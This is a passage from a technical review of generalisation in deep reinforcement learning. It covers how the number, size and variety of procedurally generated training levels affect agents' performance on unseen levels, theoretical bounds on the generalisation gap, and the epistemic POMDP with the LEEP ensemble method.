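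The CoinRun curve rises smoothly, so the point where generalisation "begins" depends on how much improvement one requires. The figure of 10,000 levels is the upper end only for these sixteen games. RandomMazes needed several times as many, perhaps because its agent sees only part of the maze, whereas the agent in Procgen's Maze normally sees all of it.

Cobbe and colleagues deliberately chose 500 training levels for the hard protocol, near the point where test scores start to rise with more levels. They wanted ordinary agents to overfit so that a better method would have room to improve the test score. The figure is therefore not a recommendation for someone who wants a reliable agent and can easily generate more levels.

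### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, such as image recognition, the score on the training data usually falls as the training set grows, because the network has more to fit. The small CoinRun network follows this pattern up to 8,000 levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, however, the training return falls from 14.0 to 10.4 and then climbs to 16.0 as levels are added. In RandomMazes, the training score rises from about 92% to 99%. Cobbe and colleagues found the same rise in many Procgen games once the training set passed a certain size.

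The initial fall occurs because adding levels gives the agent less practice on each one, while its general skill is still too weak to make up the difference. An episode of CoinRun-Platforms lasts at most 1,000 steps, so two billion steps contain at least two million episodes. With 100 levels, the agent plays each one at least 20,000 times and can memorise a great deal. With 1,600 levels, it gets a sixteenth of that practice on each.

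Cobbe and colleagues suggest that an implicit curriculum explains the later rise. PPO makes an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected, so if no episode earns a reward, the agent has no difference between actions to learn from. An untrained agent moving almost at random will sometimes reach the coin in a short level with few obstacles, and what it learns there may help it earn a reward in a harder level. The random mixture of easy and hard levels then acts as a curriculum, although nobody has put the levels in order.

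Some direct evidence suggests that hard levels alone are not enough. For each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one difficult level by hand and trained PPO only on that level. A random agent is extremely unlikely to find any reward in these levels, and after 200 million steps the mean return was 0 in all eight. Agents trained on the full distribution learn to play these games, so other levels must provide something that the hard level lacks.

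But this experiment compares one hard level with a large mixed set, which doesn't explain why a large mixed set beats a smaller one. The easy levels can't be the whole reason, because CoinRun's generator chooses each difficulty a third of the time, so a set of 100 levels has roughly the same proportion of easy ones as a set of 100,000. The larger set helps because the agent carries more over from easy levels to hard ones. An agent training on 100 levels can memorise a route through each easy one, which doesn't help it in a hard level. Memorising 100,000 levels is too slow, so the agent makes progress mainly by learning skills that also work in hard levels. This is consistent with the researchers' statement that training scores can rise if the agent generalises across its own training levels. It also means that the curriculum depends on generalisation as well as helping to explain it.

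This reading also explains why the agent trained on 6,400 levels of CoinRun-Platforms had almost no gap but a low score. An agent that lacks the skills for the harder levels fails them in both training and testing, so its failures don't widen the gap. Cobbe and colleagues make the same point about some Procgen games, where the gap is small only because both scores are poor.

Work on reordering levels gives indirect support. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a method that returns more often to levels on which the agent still seems to have something to learn. In its experiments, the method moved from easier to harder levels without any information about difficulty. In the Procgen games where this raised test scores, agents also learned their training levels at least as fast as they did without it. In two games where it didn't raise test scores, training became slower. *Learning Curricula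 in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that, in a family of grid mazes, agents trained on 6,000 levels with this kind of replay achieved higher test returns than agents that drew uniformly from all four billion or so. This suggests that the number of levels isn't all that matters. However, replay changes how often the agent repeats each level as well as the order, so it doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

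In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) made the order of levels explicit. They link each level to slightly harder versions of it, for instance with one more obstacle, and let the agent move on only once it has reached a set score. In grid worlds and a simulated walking task, their agents generalised better than agents trained on uniformly random levels or with either of two replay methods. They assume that an agent that has mastered one level needs little training to learn the next, which is the same idea as the implicit curriculum.

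A cleaner test would keep the number of levels fixed and remove the easy ones from the training set. If the curriculum explanation is right, the training score on the remaining levels should fall, especially in large sets. Cobbe and colleagues report no such experiment for CoinRun or its variants. An implicit curriculum is therefore a plausible explanation for the rise, but nobody has properly separated it from the simpler explanation that large sets force the agent to learn reusable skills.

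### Training time and run seeds

Every point on these curves comes from a fixed amount of training, so the curves reflect both how well an agent can generalise from $N$ levels and how fast it learns from them. CoinRun-Platforms is the clearest case. With unlimited levels, training took about six billion steps to converge, at a mean return of 20. The table's 16.0 was measured after about a third as many steps. With longer training, the agent with 409,600 levels might also have reached 20, or it might have levelled off earlier.

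More training can also widen the gap between training and test returns. In Heist, Keshari compared agents trained on 200 levels for 8 million and 25 million steps. The training return rose from 4.42 to 6.94, while the return on unseen levels went from 2.88 to 3.00, still no better than random play, so the gap more than doubled. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training time was not the only difference. The low test score is not specific to this set-up, since Cobbe and colleagues' published easy-mode curve for Heist ends near 2.

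The number of runs per point is also small, at five for CoinRun, four for Procgen and three for the other two games. That is plenty for the main findings. For example, the training return in CoinRun-Platforms rises by 5.6 between 1,600 levels and an unlimited supply, and the standard deviation between runs is under 0.4 at both ends. But it is too few runs to locate precisely where the gap closes. In CoinRun, the deeper network scores 97.3% on unseen levels with 8,000 training levels and 97.5% with 12,000, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. One could defend either 4,000 or 16,000 levels as "enough". By comparison, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that plan, used twenty seeds for each number of training tasks.

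When every run uses the same training levels, the spread between runs also doesn't measure the effect of which levels were chosen. This applies to the Procgen experiments in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which train on the first 200 level seeds of each game. The choice of test levels matters too. When Keshari tested the same Heist networks on three different draws of levels, the p-value for a difference between two architectures on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

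How the agent picks its actions during testing can also change the result. It can either sample from the policy's probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, Keshari tested identical networks on unseen levels and got a mean score of 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. All eleven published Procgen codebases that test on unseen levels use sampling to evaluate agents of this type, so their results are comparable in this respect, though the choice is not explicit in nine of them.

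### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The original curves describe agents from 2018 to 2020. The Procgen protocol and PPO are both still in use. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps and notes that algorithms such as PPO still have significant gaps between training and test scores in all sixteen games. But nobody seems to have repeated the full Procgen curve, from 100 to 100,000 levels, with a recent agent.

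The closest recent measurement comes from Super Mario Bros. Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They used three reward schemes. All three paid for progress and for finishing. The "collector" also earned rewards for coins and power-ups, and the "killer" for defeating enemies, while the "runner" had no extra incentive. These are the percentages of unseen levels won:

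| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

In a statistical model fitted to these results, training on ten times as many levels multiplied the odds of winning by 3.7 for the runner, 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector. For the collector, that would raise a 50% chance of winning a level to about 81%. Adding the last 40,000 levels hardly helped the runner, but it improved the collector and made the killer worse. As in the older experiments, all agents trained for the same number of steps whatever the size of the set, and Arimura and colleagues suggest that this gave the killer too little practice on each level.

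The Mario percentages look low for agents trained on so many levels, even though a level counts as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. The success rate for a single attempt must be lower still. However, the test may be harder than the training, because the test set contains only levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, a filter that the training sets apparently did not have. Arimura and colleagues give no scores on the training levels, so their results don't show how many levels are needed to close the gap between training and test performance. They do show that a current PPO agent trained on 1,000 levels still has a lot to gain from 10,000.

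Grid-world experiments also suggest that agents generalise better when they train on more levels. The main reinforcement learning agents in *Latent learning* (2025) trained on 3,072 maps, and cutting the number to 100 strongly impaired their test performance. For agents that learned by imitating an expert, 100 maps had been enough, although the two set-ups differed in other ways too. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that the more grid-world layouts agents trained on, the less their success rate dropped on new ones. In a second task, where the agent pushes objects around and combines them, the success rate on new tasks dropped by about 0.95 after training on a single set of object combinations, and still dropped by about 0.5 after training on 1,000 sets.

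There is no good evidence that agents starting from random weights need fewer levels now than in 2020. Agents that start from a pre-trained model may be different. *Witness* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to such a model on puzzle games with a fixed set of levels. In the four games that have a second set, the gains carried over to levels the model had not trained on. The paper concludes that varying the levels is unnecessary and that varying the rules matters more. Pre-training may already have given the model general skills that a PPO agent has to learn from the levels, but four games are weak evidence for dropping level variety.

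## Do the size and variety of each level matter as well as the number of levels?

In the previous section's curves, the number of levels is the number of seeds. A thousand seeds could give a thousand very different levels, or a few dozen levels that keep recurring. The outcome depends on how many distinct levels the generator can produce, which for a maze depends mostly on its size.

### Counting mazes

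In mathematical terms, a maze without loops is a spanning tree of its grid: a set of openings that connects every cell to every other by exactly one route. If a grid has $K$ possible layouts, all equally likely, then $N$ seeds miss any particular one with probability $(1-1/K)^N$. On average they therefore cover a share of

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^N.$$

For 200 seeds, this gives:

| Grid | Possible layouts | Share covered by 200 seeds |
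|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 192 | 65% |
| 4×4 | 100,352 | 0.2% |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 | 0.00004% |

The same formula gives the probability that a new seed repeats a layout from training. If a benchmark consisted only of 3×3 mazes, about 65% of its "unseen" levels would repeat training levels under different seeds, and an agent that had only memorised its 200 training levels would solve that share of the test. With 5×5 mazes, repeats are too rare to affect the score.

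Varying the start and goal positions multiplies these counts. A 3×3 grid has 72 ways to place the start and goal in different cells, which brings its total to 13,824 levels, and 200 seeds cover only 1.4% of them.

Most maze benchmarks also mix sizes. If a generator picks each side length from 3 to 25 cells with equal probability, 10,000 training seeds will produce about 435 mazes that are 3×3, enough to cover 90% of the layouts at that size, ignoring start and goal positions. One test level in 23 is also 3×3, so about 4% of test levels repeat a training layout. This repetition hardly changes the average score, but it makes the score on the smallest mazes almost worthless as evidence of generalisation.

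The number of possible mazes also depends on what counts as a cell. In Cobbe and colleagues' RandomMazes, walls occupy squares of the grid. If the rooms lie on every second square, as is common in such generators, a maze five squares wide has only 3×3 rooms and therefore 192 layouts.

Kruskal's algorithm doesn't draw layouts with equal probability either. The smallest rectangular grid where this happens has two rows of three cells and 15 possible mazes. Nine of them have an opening between the two middle cells, and six have a wall there. That wall is part of two squares of four cells. The algorithm keeps it only if the other three walls inside one of these squares all come earlier in the random order, which happens with probability

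$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}-\frac{1}{7}=\frac{5}{14}.$$

Each of the six mazes with the wall therefore has a probability of 5/84, and each of the nine without it has a probability of 1/14, which is 20% higher. Uneven probabilities reduce the number of distinct layouts that a given number of seeds produces, so the 65% above is slightly too high for Kruskal's mazes.

Duplicate levels have caused trouble in practice. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and colleagues (2025) trained agents on SimpleCrossing, a grid world where the agent passes through openings in a few walls. The generator can make so few levels that they added random noise to the observations to ensure that the agents had never seen the test observations. The noise doesn't change the layout, so an agent that tolerates small errors could still follow a memorised route. It would be safer to compare the layouts and discard any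 test level that also occurs in training. Moulin and colleagues added no noise in CoinRun because, they say, two seeds never give the same level. CoinRun has so many possible levels that repeats are unlikely, which is probably good enough.

### Training on small levels and testing on large ones

An agent that has learned to solve mazes in general should also solve mazes larger than those it trained on. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) tested this in two tasks. In the simpler one, a coloured block at one end of a corridor indicates which of two goals at the other end gives a reward. The agents trained on corridors of 5, 7 and 9 blocks. These are their success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs:

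| Corridor length | Last 12 frames only | LSTM | Memory with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (in training) | 99.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| 15 | 50.7 | 83.3 | 97.4 |
| 25 | 48.1 | 57.6 | 98.4 |
| 40 | 46.6 | 59.2 | 89.0 |

An agent that receives only the last 12 frames no longer sees the coloured block by the end of a 15-block corridor, so it has to guess. The LSTM can in principle remember the colour over any distance, but it had only learned to do so over short ones. The best network stores past frames and learns which to look up. The researchers chose the best versions of each network by their scores on unseen maps, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

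Memory helped much less in the second task, where agents searched for a goal among randomly placed walls. They trained on 1,000 maps of sizes 4 to 8. The network with attention succeeded on 94.6% of the training maps, 88.0% of new maps of the same sizes and 69.0% of maps of sizes 9 to 14. The network that received only recent frames succeeded on 90.4%, 87.3% and 70.0% of the same three sets. Larger maps lowered both networks' success rates far more than new layouts did. In a harder version, where the agent had to visit two goals in an order that depended on a coloured block, the network with attention succeeded more often on larger maps (51.5% against 39.1%).

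A low score on large maps doesn't by itself prove that the agent failed to transfer what it had learned, because large maps are also harder. In the Minecraft experiment, the larger maps had more than three times the area, but agents had only twice as many steps. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) presents mazes in which agents have to remember where objects are. Reinforcement learning could solve the 9×9 mazes, but the best algorithms of the time couldn't solve the 15×15 ones, even when trained at that size.

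*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) tested a much larger jump in maze size. Its agents, which had an LSTM and saw only their surroundings, trained on 15×15 grids (the size given in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*) and were tested on loop-free 51×51 mazes with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. Agents trained with ACCEL, a method that makes small edits to levels the agent still handles badly, solved 53% of the large mazes. Those trained with a form of prioritised level replay solved 25%, and those trained on purely random levels failed. All of them could train on an enormous number of levels, so the difference must come from which levels they trained on.

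The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall. In a maze without loops, this rule eventually takes an agent everywhere, and it works in mazes of any size because it depends only on the nearby walls. *POPGym* (2023), a benchmark for agents with memory, points out that wall following needs no memory in such mazes but can circle forever in mazes with loops. The agents had therefore learned something general, but their success on 51×51 mazes is weak evidence that they could remember which parts of a large maze they had already explored.

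The result also varies widely between training runs. *TRACED* (2025) repeated the test with ten seeds and fewer parallel copies of the environment. ACCEL solved only 20% of the 51×51 mazes, with a spread of 25 points between runs, and the paper's own method solved 27%, with a spread of 23. On 100×100 mazes, ACCEL averaged 12%, with a spread of 28. Such a large spread around such a low mean implies that one or two runs did well and the rest solved almost nothing. Whether an agent learns a rule that works at any size seems to depend partly on chance.

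A narrow field of view can help an agent generalise across level sizes, provided the task doesn't require much memory. A 9×9 patch looks much the same in a small maze as in a large one, whereas a picture of the whole maze changes with its size. *PCGRL+* (2024) found that agents with smaller observation windows often generalised better to larger maps. These agents design dungeons rather than navigate them, so the result may not carry over to navigation, where a narrow view also forces the agent to explore.

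There is little evidence on size. The Minecraft study changes little besides size, but it uses small maps and methods from 2016. The later studies test agents on much larger mazes, but they also change the structure, from scattered blocks to long corridors. Nobody seems to have compared these agents with ones trained on large mazes for the same number of steps.

### Variety inside one level

A large level can also contain more variety than a small one, so one might hope to train on fewer of them. Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2024), in *AMaze*, propose a way to measure the variety inside a maze $M$:

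$$S(M) = -\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is how often the agent receives input $i$ on the best route. A maze with four equally common inputs scores 2, and one with eight scores 3. In their mazes, signs at junctions point the way, and some of the signs are misleading. The agent sees only the walls and the sign in its current cell, plus the direction it came from. The simplest class of maze has no junctions and gives few distinct mazes, whatever the number of seeds.

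In one experiment, PPO agents trained on a single difficult maze in four rotations solved 78% of the test mazes in the best run, but only 33% in the median run. This is much better than one would expect from training on a single level of CoinRun, probably because the agent can receive only a limited set of inputs in any maze, and one maze with many signs contains a good part of that set. An agent that sees the whole maze as a picture benefits much less from this kind of variety.

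When the agents instead trained on ten mazes of increasing difficulty for the same total number of steps, the median rose to 62%, though the best run was slightly worse, at 71%. The number of mazes and their order both changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

### Generated levels and human-designed levels

A generator can produce practically endless levels and still leave out something important. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, wrote generators for four simple arcade games. Each could make roughly $10^8$ different levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. The researchers trained agents on a new level in every episode, then tested them on new generated levels and on five human-designed levels per game.

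Some agents trained at full difficulty throughout. Others started at difficulty 0, and the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. The table shows scores for the scheme that did better on the hardest generated levels, with the highest possible scores for comparison. The figures for human-designed levels are averages over all five.

| Game | Training difficulty | Generated levels | Human-designed levels |
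|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | full | 32.4 of 51.8 | 28.4 of 46.0 |
| Zelda | adaptive | 4.5 of 6.9 | 2.4 of 8.4 |
| Boulderdash | full | 8.3 of 29.8 | 7.0 of 50.0 |
| Frogs | adaptive | 0.57 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while dodging bullets, the agent reached about 62% of the maximum on both generated and human-designed levels, though this figure comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, the agents won 57% of the generated levels and none of the human-designed ones.

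To find out why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels of each game, used principal component analysis to reduce each level to two numbers, and looked for clusters. One human-designed Frogs level lay far from all the generated ones. It has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. But the other four lay near a cluster of generated levels, and the agents failed there too. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were distant outliers, yet the agent scored 7.0 on them, against 2.0 for random play. Distance measured this way therefore predicts transfer poorly, probably because two numbers leave out most of what makes a level playable.

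In Zelda, the researchers also trained agents on four of the five human-designed levels. After 60 million steps, these agents scored 1.91 on the fifth, while agents trained on endless generated levels of adaptive difficulty scored 0.96. On the hardest generated levels, the agents trained on human-designed levels scored 2.37 and the others scored 4.28. One test level is too few to recommend hand-made levels, but the result fits with the rest of the study in suggesting that a few levels similar to the test can help more than a huge number of dissimilar ones.

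### Four map generators compared

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) compared generators more directly in *Beyond Specialization*. They trained four agents, each on maps from a different generator, to control a simulated robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. The "sparse" generator scatters obstacles in an open space, "maze" builds corridors and then removes some walls, and "graph" connects random points with passages at irregular angles. The fourth, Wave Function Collapse (WFC), assembles tiles using rules about which can be adjacent, and produces warehouses, caves, labyrinths and obstacle fields. A fifth agent trained on maps from all four generators in equal shares. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, with new maps generated from new seeds every million steps.

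These are the percentages of 1,000 test maps per generator on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three run seeds:

| Test maps | Trained on sparse | Trained on maze | Trained on graph | Trained on WFC | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 84.6 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Maze | 3.3 | 75.1 | 50.9 | 58.9 | 76.7 |
| Graph | 49.6 | 65.5 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| WFC | 50.5 | 41.9 | 80.4 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
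| Mean | 50.7 | 66.8 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 91.5 |

Training on mazes transferred better to sparse maps than the reverse. The agent trained on sparse maps drove straight at the goal in mazes and hit a wall in 96.7% of them. The agent trained on mazes solved most sparse maps, but it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. The maze-trained agent also did worst of all on the WFC maps, so training on harder maps does not always help.

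Variety barely reduced the fifth agent's performance. It spent only a quarter of its training on each generator, yet on each specialist's own maps it either beat the specialist or came within half a percentage point of it. However, it had trained on all four generators, so its 91.5% doesn't show how it would do on a new one. The WFC agent's results are better evidence of that, because it averaged 84% on the three generators it had never seen. Some of its training maps were labyrinths and obstacle fields, though, so those three weren't entirely unfamiliar.

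Mazes remained hard with more variety in training. Even the fifth agent failed in almost a quarter of its attempts, mostly by running out of time. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained all the agents on all four generators. Adding a recurrent layer raised success in mazes from 70.3% to 81.0%, and giving the agents directions from a path planner instead raised it to 98.8%. An agent that sees only its surroundings and can't remember a dead end will keep driving back into it, however many kinds of map it has trained on.

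### What a seed hides

The agent trained on sparse maps has an overall success rate of 50.7%, and only the separate scores for each generator show that it is nearly perfect on one kind of map and nearly useless on another. Kirk and colleagues' main objection to benchmarks whose only control is the seed is that they hide such differences. If an agent scores badly on unseen levels, the cause could be longer routes, new colours or an unfamiliar mix of obstacles, and someone has to label the generated levels or take the generator apart to find out which.

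Using seeds alone makes two abilities especially hard to test. One is handling familiar elements in new combinations, because it is difficult to verify that a combination is new. The other is going beyond the quantities used in training. The tests on larger mazes were possible only because the researchers could set the size. Controls also allow tests that need no random levels. Godin-Dubois and colleagues could list every possible input in their mazes, so they checked each agent's response to all of them. PPO was better at following correct signs, while A2C, a related algorithm, was better at resisting misleading ones.

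Seeds have advantages too. Kirk and colleagues concede that random generation is often the only good way to get a large variety of layouts, and they think testing on held-out seeds should be the minimum standard throughout reinforcement learning. A random sample of seeds gives an unbiased estimate of performance over the whole distribution, including combinations that nobody would have thought to specify. The resulting levels are also sometimes easy to label. For example, a short program can compute the size of each maze and the length of its shortest route, and the experimenter can then report scores by either measure.

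Some environments combine seeds with controls, as Kirk and colleagues recommend. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, seeds determine the floor plans while the experimenter controls the visual style. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the experimenter can describe a level in as much detail as needed and let the generator fill in the rest. This seems the best option, because labelling only sorts the levels that a generator already makes. More seeds will not put a river in the starting row of Frogs, or move the cheese in a maze game whose generator always puts it in the same corner.

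## Why do many levels help, and why does a gap remain?

The training levels are a random sample of everything the generator can produce. If someone fixes a policy before drawing them, its mean score on the sample gets closer to its mean over all levels as the sample grows. For scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of mazes solved, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result in probability theory) gives the margin of error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

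$$|J_{\text{train}} - J| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

At 95% confidence, 200 levels give the true score to within 9.6 percentage points, and 10,000 levels give it to within 1.4.

Training, however, searches a huge number of policies for one that scores well on these levels, so a guarantee has to cover every policy the search might return. A description of $k$ bits can pick out any of $2^k$ policies, and covering all of them widens the margin to

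$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

A general rule for solving mazes takes the same number of bits however many mazes the agent trains on. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the margin is 19 percentage points with 10,000 levels and 6 with 100,000. A list of memorised routes gets longer with every level. Even at 3 bits per level, $k$ equals $3N$ and the margin never falls below 100 points, so there is no guarantee.

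More levels are also harder to memorise. In the empty-room experiment by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, agents could memorise random rewards in 1,000 levels but not in 10,000. They had no such difficulty with normal rewards. With enough levels, an agent therefore needs a general rule to get a high training score. But the difficulty of memorising can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on 1,000 levels with normal rewards did almost perfectly on unseen levels, even though they could have memorised all 1,000. A general rule is presumably also quicker to learn, because practice on any level improves it, while practising a memorised route helps only in that level.

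### What the bounds guarantee

Bounds like this are far too loose to predict the curves that researchers measure. A network with 600,000 32-bit weights takes 19.2 million bits to describe, so the formula would require about 665 million levels to guarantee a gap below 10 percentage points. In CoinRun, the deeper network's gap fell below one percentage point with 8,000 levels. The formula must hold for every possible setting of the weights, including those that training would never produce.

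*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) derives a similar bound for agents that remember everything that has happened so far. It limits how far the best policy on $N$ sampled levels can fall short of the best policy for the whole distribution. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it also contains the logarithm of the number of possible policies, and that logarithm grows exponentially with the number of time steps. With only two states, two actions and two possible costs, it is roughly $8^T$ for $T$ steps, or about a billion for ten steps.

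They also proved that no better bound holds for all problems. In their counterexample, each level has its own $T$-digit binary number. The digits appear one at a time as the agent moves (with a little noise), and the right final action depends on all of them. An agent that sees some of the numbers in training learns nothing about the others. For $T=20$ there are about a million levels, and a random sample of a million would miss about 37% of them. Generalising across mazes is much easier, because what an agent learns about walls in one maze also holds in the next.

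Tamar and colleagues obtained better guarantees by adding a penalty term to the training objective. The penalty makes learning stable, which means that removing one training level changes the resulting policy's performance only slightly. An agent that memorises routes is unstable, because removing a level from training can make it fail that level.

Similarity between levels isn't enough for a guarantee either. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) proved in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that learning to generalise across environments can take an infeasible amount of interaction in the worst case, even when the environments have very similar rewards and transitions, share an optimal policy, and are each easy to solve on their own. A stricter similarity condition makes learning to generalise feasible.

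*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging bound, which improves as the nearest training task gets closer to the test task. The bound rests on the assumption that any policy earns similar returns in tasks that are close together. According to the paper, this assumption may fail when tasks are combinatorial and change abruptly. Mazes change in this way. In the 3×3 example from the start of this report, moving a single wall sent the mouse left instead of right at E, so a policy that solved one maze would fail completely in its nearest neighbour.

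These results explain why more levels should help when the levels have something in common, and why nobody can guarantee that 10,000 will be enough. None of them predicts how many levels a given game needs.

### Guessing the label of a picture

An agent may have learned all it reasonably can from its training levels and still be unsure what to do in a new one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that standard reinforcement learning handles this situation badly, and that this accounts for part of the gap.

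Their simplest example is close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to assign it to one of ten categories. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again from the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the future return of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

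On new pictures, the agent either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Training had not discouraged this, because the agent had learned the right label for every training picture and no longer made mistakes on them. Two variants had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

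Suppose, for example, that given everything the agent has learned, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1.

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −8.0 |
| Guess at random, with fixed probabilities 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 | −1.7 |
| Guess "shirt", then guess uniformly at random | −1.2 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.5 |

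The first policy loses 20 points in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. The last policy, which needs to remember its earlier guesses, makes no mistakes with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood, which gives the numbers in the second row. If the agent were certain of the label, all four policies would guess right the first time.

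### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent doesn't see everything that matters. The picture of a shirt determines its label, but the agent doesn't know the rule that connects pictures to labels, so the label of a new picture is hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

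Formally, let $D$ be everything the agent could observe in its training levels. Many different worlds $M$ are consistent with $D$. Each $M$ is a complete account of how all levels work, including the unseen ones. At the start of each episode, the epistemic POMDP draws one such world from the posterior distribution $P(M\,|\,D)$, which gives the probability of each world in light of the training data, and the agent isn't told which. The expected return of a policy is then

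$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M|D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in world $M$. If the prior beliefs behind $P(M\,|\,D)$ are right, this equals the policy's expected return on test levels. The policy to look for is therefore the one that solves the epistemic POMDP, which can differ from the one that does best on the training levels.

The difference can be extreme. In another of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between three actions in one of two equally likely worlds. "Stay" always earns 0. "Switch 1" earns 1 in world A and −2 in world B, and "switch 2" earns the reverse. Staying is not the best action in either world, but an agent without memory should always stay, because either switch loses 0.5 on average. An agent with memory should try one of the switches. It loses 0.5 on average at the first step, but it can then tell from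 the reward which world it is in and earn 1 on every later step.

Mazes work the same way. An agent that has fully understood how to read mazes can take the shortest route from the picture, but one that has learned from 200 mazes will sometimes misread a new one, so it should notice when it's getting nowhere and try another corridor. A policy that has no memory and always takes the most probable action can't do this. When the agent walks into a wall, the picture stays the same, so it chooses the same action again until the episode ends. This may also explain why Keshari's networks did so much worse in Miner when they always took the most probable action than when they sampled their actions.

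Acting randomly is less effective, however, than knowing when to explore. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a branching path that has a reward at either the far left or the far right end. Without memory, the best plan is to choose a side at random at the first junction and then keep to it, which reaches the reward in half of all attempts. If there are ten junctions and the agent deviates from its plan 10% of the time at each one after the first, it succeeds in only 19% of attempts, because it also needs nine correct turns in a row. PPO usually encourages randomness through a bonus for unpredictable actions, which applies whether or not the agent is unsure.

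If the gap comes from the agent's uncertainty, it should close as training levels are added, as it did in CoinRun and RandomMazes. With enough mazes, the agent learns to interpret new ones reliably and has less need to experiment.

### LEEP

Nobody can calculate $P(M\,|\,D)$ for a game like Procgen's Maze, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. Their method is called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP).

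LEEP trains four PPO policies, each on its own set of levels drawn at random with replacement from the 200. Because some levels are drawn more than once, each policy sees about 126 of the 200 on average. A level that one policy has trained on may be new to another, so how much the policies disagree shows roughly how uncertain an agent should be.

The four are then combined into one policy. For each action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

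$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{m(a)}{\sum_{\text{actions } b} m(b)}, \qquad \text{where } m(a) = \max_{i} \pi_i(a|s).$$

If three policies give the mouse a 100% chance of going left and the fourth gives it a 100% chance of going right, the combined policy sends it each way half the time. Averaging the policies would send it left 75% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues chose the maximum rather than the average so that the agent never rules out an action to which one of the four policies gives a high probability. During training, a penalty also pulls each policy towards the combined one, so where the policies disagree, it pushes them all towards trying several actions.

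In tests on four Procgen games with large gaps, LEEP beat PPO on unseen levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. In Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on unseen levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, and so did a version that averaged the policies.

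LEEP does much worse in other games. Zisselman and colleagues later ran it on all sixteen games. On unseen levels, it scored 3.2 in StarPilot, where PPO scored 24.9, and 1.1 in Miner, where PPO scored 7.8. Its training scores in these games were also very low, so it had failed to learn them. These results are therefore stronger evidence about LEEP as an algorithm than about the epistemic POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues admit that four networks are a crude approximation of all the worlds consistent with the training data.

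### Mazes with invisible walls

Zisselman and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if they removed whatever the agent could memorise from its observations. They hid the walls and the cheese in Maze, so the agent saw only a spot marking its own position, and they gave it a memory. The agent trained on 128 levels with fixed colours.

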